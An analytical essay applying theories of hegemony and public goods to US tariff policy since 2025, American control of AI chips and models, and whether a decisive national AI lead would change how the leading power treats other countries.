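By Gowa's reasoning, a rival should make a hegemon more generous to its allies. A rival can also help weaker states directly by giving them an alternative. If access to the hegemon is worth 100 to a country and its best alternative is worth 70, the hegemon can charge up to 30. If a rival then offers access worth 85, the hegemon can charge no more than 15.

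But if the rival threatens to invade, standing alone becomes less attractive. The country's outside option might fall from 70 to 50, which would let its protector charge up to 50, so a threatened ally is easier to exploit than one that could change sides. The United States treated western Europe and Japan fairly generously after 1945, although they had good reason to fear the Soviet Union. This suggests it wanted to strengthen them as well as keep them from defecting.

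The United States was less restrained elsewhere. Lanoszka points to its conduct in Southeast Asia and Latin America as evidence that the Cold War did not reliably make it a benign leader. Daniel Berger and colleagues found in 2013 that countries where the Central Intelligence Agency had intervened later imported more from the United States. The increase was largest for goods in which American producers were less competitive, which looks more like a favour to American exporters than a way to build up an ally.

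A rival to the hegemon therefore helps a weaker state most when that state could plausibly change sides or when its strength matters to the hegemon. States with neither advantage may gain nothing from the competition.

### Does hegemony pay?

A hegemon is probably more willing to provide public goods if it believes that leadership is profitable. Many writers in the 1970s and 1980s thought leadership was unprofitable, at least in the long run, because the leader paid for defence and open markets while other countries free-rode and caught up. Norrlof and Wohlforth's *Raison de l'Hégémonie (The Hegemon's Interest)* (2019) addresses the question with a theory of the costs and benefits of hegemony for the leading state.

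In *America's Global Advantage* (2010), Carla Norrlof argued that the United States gained more from hegemony than it spent because its large market, its currency and its armed forces reinforced one another. Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth argued that alliances also gave the United States leverage in economic negotiations. Daniel Drezner replied in 2013 that military dominance brings little economic benefit on its own, and that the main benefits appear when a state is also dominant economically.

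The disagreement is hard to settle because the benefits of hegemony may depend on one another, and nobody can observe what the United States would have earned without its alliances. If a state gains 10 from its market power and 10 from its currency and spends 25 on its armed forces, it seems to lose 5. But if its military protection makes other countries more willing to hold its currency and accept its trade terms, much of that 20 may come from the military spending, and cutting the armed forces would save less than it appears to.

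The economist Jagdish Bhagwati thought that the United States had once been an altruistic hegemon and became selfish as its position weakened. Hamada replied that it had always been selfish, but that its interests had roughly matched the world's while it was dominant. Hamada's explanation fits the simple model, in which a power whose share of output falls from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts its supply of the public good from 25 units to 9 with no change in its motives.

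### Who decides at home?

Even if hegemony benefits the country as a whole, the people who gain from it may not be the people who pay for it. Frieden (2026) argues in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* that we can't understand a hegemon's goals without studying its domestic politics. A communist hegemon would build a different order from a mercantilist one, even if the two were equally powerful. We also can't simply infer a government's goals from its behaviour, because it may be bluffing or bargaining.

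Olson's reasoning about rulers also applies to interest groups. He estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's income-earning capacity, so it bears less than 1 percent of any damage it does to the economy. It can come out ahead even if a policy costs the country almost a hundred times what the lobby gains. The lobbyists who set the rates in the Smoot-Hawley tariff had little reason to consider the rest of the country, let alone foreigners.

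Domestic groups can also restrain a hegemon. Frieden points out that exporting a good that matters greatly to a foreign country may be very profitable, so the firms that export it will oppose withholding it. Trade networks also create supporters in other countries. As more firms profit from a network, they gain money and influence, which they can use to keep their governments in it. The process can also reverse, as each country that leaves weakens the groups elsewhere that want to stay.

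Giving power to broader groups should therefore reduce waste, but it won't necessarily protect foreigners. McGuire and Olson proved that if a majority earns a large enough share of national income, it will take nothing from the minority and supply the ideal amount of public goods, because it would bear so much of the damage from high taxes. Voters in a hegemonic state earn very little of other countries' income, so by the same argument they have hardly any reason to spare foreigners, or colonial subjects such as the Indians who paid Britain's cotton duties.

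The table gives the direction in which each condition pushes and some ways to observe it.

| Condition | Likely effect | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Large encompassing interest | More provision, though a very large share leaves others little | The hegemon's share of world output and its income from trade, investment and lending abroad |
| Long time horizon | More care for countries it profits from, but less need for rules that would protect it after decline | Whether it keeps agreements when breaking them would bring a quick gain |
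| Good outside options for others | Less extraction | Other suppliers' share of key inputs, and how long it takes to switch to them |
| Ability to withhold the good | More provision and more extraction | Whether it has cut countries off, and what it charges those that stay |
| Rival power | Better terms for valuable allies and states that could change sides, but possibly worse terms for frightened ones | The terms it gives undecided states compared with those it gives dependent ones |
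| Broad domestic interests in control | Less waste at home, with weak protection for foreigners | Which groups gain from foreign policy, and which can block it |

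## What is the United States doing with its power and its AI lead?

After 1945 the United States treated its main allies much as the benevolent version of the theory predicts. It helped them rebuild, mostly followed the rules it had written, and gave them a say in decisions. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (2026) attributes this to the Cold War, because American leaders thought they needed prosperous allies to contain the Soviet Union. The United States still acted alone when leadership became expensive. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, which broke the central promise of the postwar monetary system. He also put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports and kept it for four months, until other countries agreed to revalue their currencies. Walt thinks the United States became careless after the Soviet collapse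 but still directed its hostility at declared adversaries rather than its partners.

Since January 2025, President Trump's administration has demanded payment from allies and rivals. One of its senior economists defended this in terms similar to Kindleberger's.

### The case for making others pay

In an April 2025 speech, Stephen Miran, then chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said the United States provides two global public goods (*CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, 2025). It protects other countries, and it supplies the dollars and Treasury bonds that the world uses for trade and savings. For example, he said, China and Brazil can trade with each other in dollars even though neither country's currency is both trusted and easy to convert.

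Miran argued that Americans bear the cost of both goods. Taxpayers fund the armed forces. Foreign demand for dollars keeps the currency strong, which makes American products expensive abroad, and he partly blames this for the loss of more than a third of manufacturing jobs since their peak. He wants the United States to keep supplying both goods and other countries to stop free riding. They could accept American tariffs without retaliating, buy more American products, spend more on defence and American weapons, build factories in the United States, or send money to the Treasury.

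Miran expects foreigners to bear much of the cost of the tariffs because countries with large trade surpluses can't easily find another market as big as the American one, while Americans can make things at home or buy them elsewhere. This is the reasoning behind the optimal tariff, but he goes further and says the United States can gain even if other countries retaliate fully.

The complaint about defence is partly justified, since rich allies have long relied on American forces when they could have paid for larger ones of their own. The complaint about the dollar is weaker, because foreigners have paid for the Treasury bonds they hold, and Miran concedes that their demand keeps American borrowing rates low. If that demand lowers the rate by half a percentage point, the United States saves $5 billion a year on every $1 trillion it owes. Inter Press Service similarly objects that the United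 States has long benefited from cheap borrowing and seigniorage. Phenomenal World (2025) also disputes Miran's claim that the dollar's central role makes it harmfully strong.

A bigger problem is that Miran did not put a price on either good, so nobody can tell when other countries have paid their share and anything more would be a rent. He also said at one point that the tariff revenue finances public goods, and later that it pays for tax cuts and reduces the deficit. These accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because government revenue is pooled. But a country that pays a tariff so that Americans can pay less income tax is not obviously sharing the cost of its own defence.

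### Tariffs and the courts

The Budget Lab at Yale University has estimated the average tariff on American imports at each stage, and the Korean news report *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* (정, 2026) gives the figures.

| Date | Average tariff |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.5% |
| April 2025, just after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs | Nearly 23% |
| February 2026, just before the Supreme Court ruled | 13.8% |
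| Late November 2026 | 11.2% |
| If the latest proposals take effect | 13.9% |

Krugman (2026), in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, puts the current tariff rate at only about 7 percent. He says it is this low because importers have found ways around the tariffs and the government has granted many exemptions, and he singles out those for AI companies that import chips from Asia. The rate is still nearly three times what it was before Trump returned to office.

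The Supreme Court struck down most of the 2025 tariffs on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It ruled 6–3 that a 1977 law on national emergencies does not let the president impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The tariffs in the case included 10 percent on all trading partners, up to 25 percent on Canada and Mexico, and up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. In November importers were still trying to get $166 billion back, according to Rogelberg (2026, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*).

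Trump immediately imposed a new 10 percent tariff on most imports, under a law on balance-of-payments deficits that no president had used before. A divided trade court found this tariff unlawful too (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Appeals Latest Legal Setback to His Tariff Regime Rollout* (2026) covers the ruling and the appeal). The ruling made little practical difference because the court declined to block the tariff for everyone, and an appeals court then put the judgment on hold (Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026)).

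The 10 percent tariff expired in July, and the administration replaced it the same day with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies that it said had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Peter Harrell, a trade lawyer who served under President Biden, called this reason a pretext, as quoted in *Trump Admin Announces New Double-Digit Tariffs on 60 Countries* (Rainey, 2026). On 25 November the administration proposed more tariffs on 14 trading partners that it accuses of having too much industrial capacity. These cannot take effect before a public hearing on 25 January, according to *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (The Korea Times, 2026).

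If they do take effect, the average tariff will be almost exactly what it was before the Supreme Court ruled. The courts have slowed the president, since the investigation behind the November proposals took eight months, but so far their rulings have not changed tariff levels much. Trump has also used other tools, banning some Canadian imports in September in disputes over cars, dairy products and alcohol, as McClelland and Wong (2026) record in *TPC Tariff Tracker*.

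### What partners gave up

Walt calls the American strategy predatory hegemony, meaning that a dominant state seeks the larger share of every exchange, with allies as well as rivals. Suppose that in one deal the United States gains 5 and an ally gains 8, while in another the United States gains 2 and the ally loses 1. A benevolent hegemon would take the first deal, but a predatory one would take the second, giving up 3 to come out ahead of its ally.

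Walt's examples show a government that asks for as much as it thinks it can get, which is not quite the same as making choices like that. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal, partly to keep American support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea promised to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Ukraine, Pakistan, Australia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo offered access to minerals, or part ownership of them.

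The November proposals keep these bargains in place. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland would face tariffs of no more than 15 percent. Vietnam would face 20 percent if it reaches a trade agreement and 35 percent if it doesn't, and India 17 or 25 percent. The threat of 35 percent makes Vietnam willing to concede more for an agreement. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, defends the lower rates by saying the deals already solve many of the problems with excess capacity.

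Some demands had nothing to do with trade or defence. Trump imposed a 40 percent tariff on Brazil to get its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, pardoned. Brazil refused, and Trump lifted part of the tariff in November 2025, after it had helped push up food prices in the United States. The tariff is hard to see as burden sharing, and it failed as an attempt to collect a rent.

The United States still helps other countries when it wants to. In October 2025 the Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion currency swap line, the kind of emergency lending that Kindleberger wanted from a stabilizer. But Argentina is not an important trading partner, and Walt thinks it got the money because its president, Javier Milei, openly admires Trump. If the United States rescues only its political friends, its crisis lending is a club good, and a country could lose access to it at the next election.

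Walt points out that allies will stop believing Trump's threats to withdraw military protection if he never carries them out, and that he will have nothing left to threaten them with if he does.

### How they reduced their dependence

In *Davos 2026*, a speech to the World Economic Forum, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney (2026) agreed with Miran that American hegemony had helped provide public goods. He listed open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for settling disputes. He also admitted that Canada had known the strongest countries exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, and had mostly kept quiet because the arrangement was useful.

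Carney and Miran disagree about what happens when the hegemon starts to charge. Miran expects other countries to pay because they have no alternative. Carney said that "hegemons cannot continually monetize their relationships", because their allies will diversify. Clayton and colleagues' model of economic coercion leads to a prediction much like Carney's.

Canada has tried to act on this. Carney said it had signed 12 trade and security deals on four continents in six months, had agreed to join the European Union's defence procurement scheme, and had just concluded partnerships with China and Qatar. He wants to double exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. If those countries now buy a quarter of Canada's exports and exports to the United States stay the same, doubling would raise their share to 40 percent. Even then, the United States would buy the other 60 percent,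 leaving Canada very exposed.

Other countries have made similar moves. After Trump raised the tariff on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025, Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, went to a summit in Tianjin, China, with the leaders of China and Russia. China, Japan and South Korea held their first trade talks in five years. The European Union signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. Trump's actions don't fully explain these talks and deals, since some of the negotiations began long before 2025. Moving supply chains is also much harder than signing agreements.

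Carney also argued that countries should share the cost of becoming less dependent because that is cheaper than each doing it alone. When they negotiate with a hegemon one at a time, he said, they compete to be the most accommodating. That is roughly what happened in 2025, when Japan bought a lower tariff and South Korean exporters were at a disadvantage until their government did the same.

### Structure or one president?

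American policy changed within weeks while the balance of power hardly changed, which points to the president as the cause. Walt blames Trump's habit of treating every relationship as a transaction and his belief that the United States has enormous and lasting leverage over nearly every country. He adds that more experienced advisers held Trump back in his first term. Jones (2026), in *Trump’s "forever" tariffs are kicking in for the long haul*, sees the tariffs as an instrument of personal power. Trump does not seem to be following public opinion. The November proposals came just after his party had lost the midterm elections, and 62 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported efforts to repeal his tariffs.

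According to the structural explanation, leadership becomes less worthwhile as other countries catch up, so any president would eventually ask them to contribute. Nixon's import surcharge is an early example. President Biden kept most of Trump's first-term tariffs on China and restricted its access to advanced chips. But the explanation fits pressure on China better than pressure on Canada. The Soviet threat made the United States more generous to its main allies, and a growing Chinese challenge should have the same effect. Walt thinks predation is the wrong strategy when there are several great powers, because other countries can turn to a different one.

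A declining hegemon could also exploit its goodwill while it still has some, like the sellers Telser warned about who cheat their customers. American behaviour fits this explanation, but if Walt is right that Trump expects American leverage to last, an expectation of decline is not the motive.

Structure is better at explaining who could resist. China dominates the market for refined rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and it obtained a truce. According to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, Trump and Xi Jinping apparently agreed to limit new American tariffs on China to 20 percent in total. Of the conditions that favour provision or extraction, outside options seem to have mattered most here. (China still faces the highest tariffs of all, because the older duties of roughly 25 percent come on top.)

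So the president's beliefs probably explain why the United States began to charge its allies, and its market power explains why many of them paid. The policy may also outlast the beliefs, because the government will come to rely on the money. The Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* estimates that the July tariffs alone will raise $581 billion over the budget period. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, cited by 정, estimates about $900 billion up to 2036. A successor who repealed the tariffs would have to replace that revenue or borrow more.

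### What the government does with the AI lead

Washington has more control over AI hardware than over AI models. The best AI chips depend on American designs and technology, so the Commerce Department can decide who may buy them, even when a factory in Taiwan makes them.

The Biden administration planned a rule capping the number of chips that most countries could buy. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, and in July the government's *AI Action Plan* promised American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order of the same month, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created a programme in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The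 order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries.

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its declaration is not binding. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Most members have something the United States needs, such as chip factories, specialized materials or money.

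The Gulf states received their chips on more specific terms. When the United States and the Emirates announced a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirates promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to align their security rules with American ones to keep the chips from American adversaries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approvals came with security and reporting requirements.

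Walt points to another possible payment. Around the time the Emirates got special access to chips, influential people there and elsewhere bought billions of dollars' worth of tokens from a cryptocurrency business linked to Trump's family. The timing does not prove that the purchases were payment for the access. If they were, the rent went to the president's family rather than to the United States.

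The government has directly asked for a share of the money from chip sales to China. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in return for export licences. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the government instead put a 25 percent import tariff on such chips, which it can collect when they pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

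A licence costs the government almost nothing, so nearly all of this money is a rent, but it is not clear who pays it. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and the government takes 25. If Nvidia would otherwise have sold it for 75, the Chinese buyer pays the whole 25. If Nvidia would have charged 100 anyway, its shareholders pay. The arrangement also weakens the security case for export controls, because giving the Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China.

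The government has since tightened the controls on computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. Renting had let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The table classifies these policies, together with the older ones on which Miran and Walt disagree.

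| Policy | Classification | Where people could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Military protection | Club good for allies | Deterring a general war also benefits countries outside the alliances |
| Use of the dollar in trade | Close to a public good | The United States can cut off banks, and it earns seigniorage |
| Lower tariffs in return for investment | Rent | Miran would call the investment a contribution to public goods |
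| AI export programme | Club good | Customers who come to depend on American systems may have to pay more later |
| Pax Silica | Club good | Steadier supplies may also help countries that are not members |
| Chips for the Gulf | Club good, with some rent | Gulf investors may have wanted to build American data centres anyway |
| Share of revenue from chip sales to China | Rent | Nvidia's shareholders may pay much of it |
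| Limits on remote access to chips | Exclusion from a club good | Supporters could call it a public good if it prevents dangerous uses of AI |

The export programme is the hardest to judge, because the government's current subsidies to its customers could reflect generosity or a plan to charge them later. A country that builds its hospitals and ministries around American models and chips would find it expensive to switch. The executive order's stated aim is to reduce dependence on adversaries, which leaves room for dependence on the United States.

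### What the companies share

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rather than the American government, own the leading AI models and decide who may use them. They sell access in most countries on much the same terms as at home. The models are club goods in the ordinary commercial sense, because the companies charge for access and can refuse it. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The companies made these decisions themselves, though both were consistent with American policy.

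The strongest models are not on sale. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report of November 2026, describes internal models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate among staff about whether future models should stay inside the companies. Neither foreign governments nor most American firms can buy these models. Britain has had limited early access. In late 2024 its AI Security Institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The British government learns from such tests what is coming, but it gets no right to use the models and no guarantee that the companies will keep cooperating.

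Some of what American companies produce is free to everyone. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI cannot take the weights back, and one user's copy leaves no less for others, so they are a public good in the strict sense. So are published research and repairs to open-source software. If an American company uses AI to find a flaw and the software's maintainers fix it, every user can install the repair. But the companies have not released the weights of their best models, which earn them money and could be misused.

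### Do Chinese models give others an alternative?

The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best publicly available American models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on a widely used index, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

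A model that is a few months old is good enough for many purposes, which limits what anyone can charge for American models. This limit is much weaker for a country that has to defend its networks against attackers who have the best model.

The weights are free, but running a large model takes many advanced chips, and a country that cannot buy those from American suppliers has to make do with fewer or weaker ones. The Chinese developers have the same problem. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times report of November 2026, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to Nvidia chips. The American government can therefore make the alternative worse, though it cannot remove the models that people have already downloaded.

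Chinese companies could also stop sharing their models' weights. In mid-November Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Free models attract users, as cheap access to a new payment system does, but their developers may see less reason to give them away once they have enough customers. A government that wants a lasting alternative would need its own engineers and computers to keep improving the weights it already has. Carney said at Davos that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the largest cloud companies).

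### The Paris Call

Canada was also one of six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with France and ten companies. The signatories promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, a report in The Next Web.

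The United States and China did not sign. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The promises are so weak that we can infer little from the American absence about how the United States would respond to a serious agreement. But a warning about a dangerous failure is useful to everyone who hears it. If the signatories publish their alerts, the United States will benefit without having promised anything in return, and the leading AI power will be free riding on smaller countries.

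## How would a decisive AI lead change the incentives?

Chinese models that anyone can download currently limit what the United States can charge for access to AI. A decisive AI lead, meaning one so large and lasting that no other state or coalition can resist or replace its holder, would remove that limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher bar in 2014 with the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A hegemon can collect rents long before that point, as Britain did in China.

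A lead of months is worth much more when progress is fast. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months behind. If AI's capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that a narrow lead could be decisive if AI learns to keep improving itself, but that a country gains more by putting AI to use if progress soon hits limits.

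Even a 64-fold advantage is temporary if progress eventually slows, because the rival reaches the same limit six months later. The leader would have to use those months to stop the rival's programme or to gain something the rival could not take back.

### How one country could pull away

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their power grids and other infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat those nuclear weapons too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance would be enough to leave them defenceless.

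Forethought, a research group, asks whether the leader could pull away just by growing, without attacking anyone. At present a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could, and the new workers would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought uses this equation:

output after t years = Y / (1 − kYt)

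Here Y is the starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. In the table, k is 0.001 and the leader starts with 60 percent of world output. The table assumes no trade between the leader and the rest of the world.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

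If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the leader's share would stay at 60 percent. The equation cannot hold for long, since it makes the leader's output infinite before year 17, but it shows how a moderate lead could become an enormous one.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as a single economy. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

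No country makes everything it needs, and chips in particular depend on suppliers in many countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and at such growth rates it would soon recover. It might not have to stop trading, because it could win a deal that preserved its lead by threatening to.

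All of this depends on growth much faster than any country has ever had. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

### Why rivals might keep up

Forethought considers imitation the most serious objection to its argument. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, a single graph of the results made similar models much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on a better model's answers, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to copy it.

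Trade would also spread the technology. AI can do the thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would earn a great deal by having their systems teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

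In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader replies that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because no human researcher would know them or be able to sell them. The reader concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world with a large enough head start, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument answers the concern about spying well, but it does not help with the German robots, because the leader has to reveal something to sell it.

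Inventing a technology first may also matter less than using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that earlier general-purpose technologies shifted power toward the countries that used them most widely. The United States overtook its rivals in the late nineteenth century by spreading new machinery throughout its economy, although Germany led in chemistry. Participants at a conference summarized in Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) said that the United States leads in building advanced models but lags in adopting them. Ding's argument is less reassuring if AI systems can themselves do the slow work of retraining staff and reorganizing firms.

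Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader can destroy or intercept 99 percent of them, three still get through and could destroy three cities. A leader would need to be nearly certain that its defences would work before it risked an attack, and it could not test them against a real nuclear strike. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would overcome even this obstacle. But nuclear weapons offer little protection against high prices, since a government can hardly threaten nuclear war when a foreign supplier charges more for its AI.

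Rivals could also act before the lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it already deters the great powers from seeking such a lead. In a partial precedent, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back and China got the bomb. A rival would also have to recognize the last moment when sabotage could work, and leaders who are unsure tend to wait.

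A decisive lead is therefore possible, but it probably takes both very fast progress and a determined effort to keep the technology from spreading. Forethought thinks the groups most likely to make that effort are an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries and a small group that has seized power. A state that shared its best technology freely would probably never get a decisive lead, so any state that gets one will already be used to withholding things.

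### Expert forecasts and the cost of empire

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. Brandt and Segal published the results in July in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, 46 percent expected the ability to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a point near the middle. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over.

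The Council recruited its own members and people from partner institutes, and 84 percent of respondents were based in North America, so the results do not represent experts in general. They are also weak evidence about a decisive lead by one state, because concentration could mean two or three suppliers in different countries still competing for customers, or three American companies with China far behind. The respondents agreed more about who would benefit. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 68 percent expected productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors.

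The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google head Eric Schmidt, who also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect two leaders, the United States and China, to hold each other back. Their essay on AI empires appeared in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 and in Chinese as Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). In their account, each country can make others dependent on its models, chips and data centres without conquering them. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing power grid and too few minerals, while China has plenty of electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips.

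Ferguson and colleagues think money may decide the contest. They argue that a great power can manage only two of three things at once: a technological lead, global commitments and generous welfare at home. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. They also recall that when Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made its existing fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while also starting to pay old-age pensions. An AI breakthrough could likewise wipe out the previous leader's advantage.

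Watt objects in a Substack note that debt is not a crushing burden for a government that borrows in a currency it issues. He is right that such a government need not run out of money, but it can still run short of electricity, engineers and chips, so it still has to choose. If it has to cut something, global commitments are the easiest to cut, because foreigners have no vote. The pressure to cut would be greatest during the AI race. A country that won the race and then grew as fast as Forethought imagines could have the resources for all three.

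### Would the leader still need other countries?

Olson argued that a ruler's restraint depends on having a stake in other people's output. AI could reduce that stake. Beckley (2020), in *Rogue Superpower*, predicted that the United States would stay the strongest country but lose interest in leading the others. Automated factories at home would replace supply chains abroad, and software would replace foreign call centres. Armed drones stationed near likely conflicts would help contain rivals. The United States could then demand more for its protection, or leave most of its allies to defend themselves.

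Beckley gives a different reason why the United States would need allies less: its rivals are aging. In 2020 he expected Russia and China to divert money from weapons to pensions. Beckley (2025), in *The Age of American Unilateralism*, says instead that they are arming quickly despite their shrinking populations, while America's allies rearm slowly, which makes them more dangerous to defend. He reaches the same conclusion from nearly opposite premises, so it is hard to see what would count against it.

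Beckley's argument about labour has been more consistent. American exports are only 11 percent of national output, against a world average of 30 percent, and AI could make the country even more self-sufficient. But Beckley also warns that a fortress economy would leave the United States far poorer than it could be. Forethought's example of the German factories also suggests that the leader would lose by isolating itself, because AI that can do cognitive work but not yet physical work makes foreign factories and workers more valuable. The leader's stake in other countries may therefore rise at first and fall only when robots can do the physical work too.

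Beckley writes about how one state treats others. A related argument, which starts from countries that depend on oil revenue, is about how a state treats its own citizens. Governments usually pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive people pay more tax. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to pay for them, and one that got its money from a few AI companies might have almost none.

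Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, though. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt share more of the money. Norway shared its oil wealth because it was already a well-run democracy when it found the oil.

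Foreigners cannot protect themselves by voting in the leading state, and if its lead is decisive, they cannot do so by threatening it either. They would also lose some help from inside the country, because the exporters who now defend their foreign customers would matter less to a government that no longer depended on export earnings.

### Could generosity become cheap?

AI may also lower the cost of helping. A system that can design a vaccine, translate a textbook or find a flaw in widely used software could do so for the price of some computing time. In the simple model, a leading power supplies an amount G = (10s / c)² of a public good, where s is the share of the output it captures and c is the cost of each unit. The table compares a hegemon roughly like the present one with two versions of a self-sufficient one.

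| Share captured | Cost per unit | Public good supplied | Left for the leader after costs | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 95 |

If only the leader's stake falls, the leader supplies almost nothing. If the cost also falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the leader supplies more than before, and everyone else is more than twice as well off. Supply depends on the ratio of stake to cost, so it falls only when the stake shrinks by a larger proportion than the cost. For example, if the stake drops from 0.3 to 0.05, a sixth of its earlier level, and the cost also drops to a sixth, the leader still supplies exactly 9 units.

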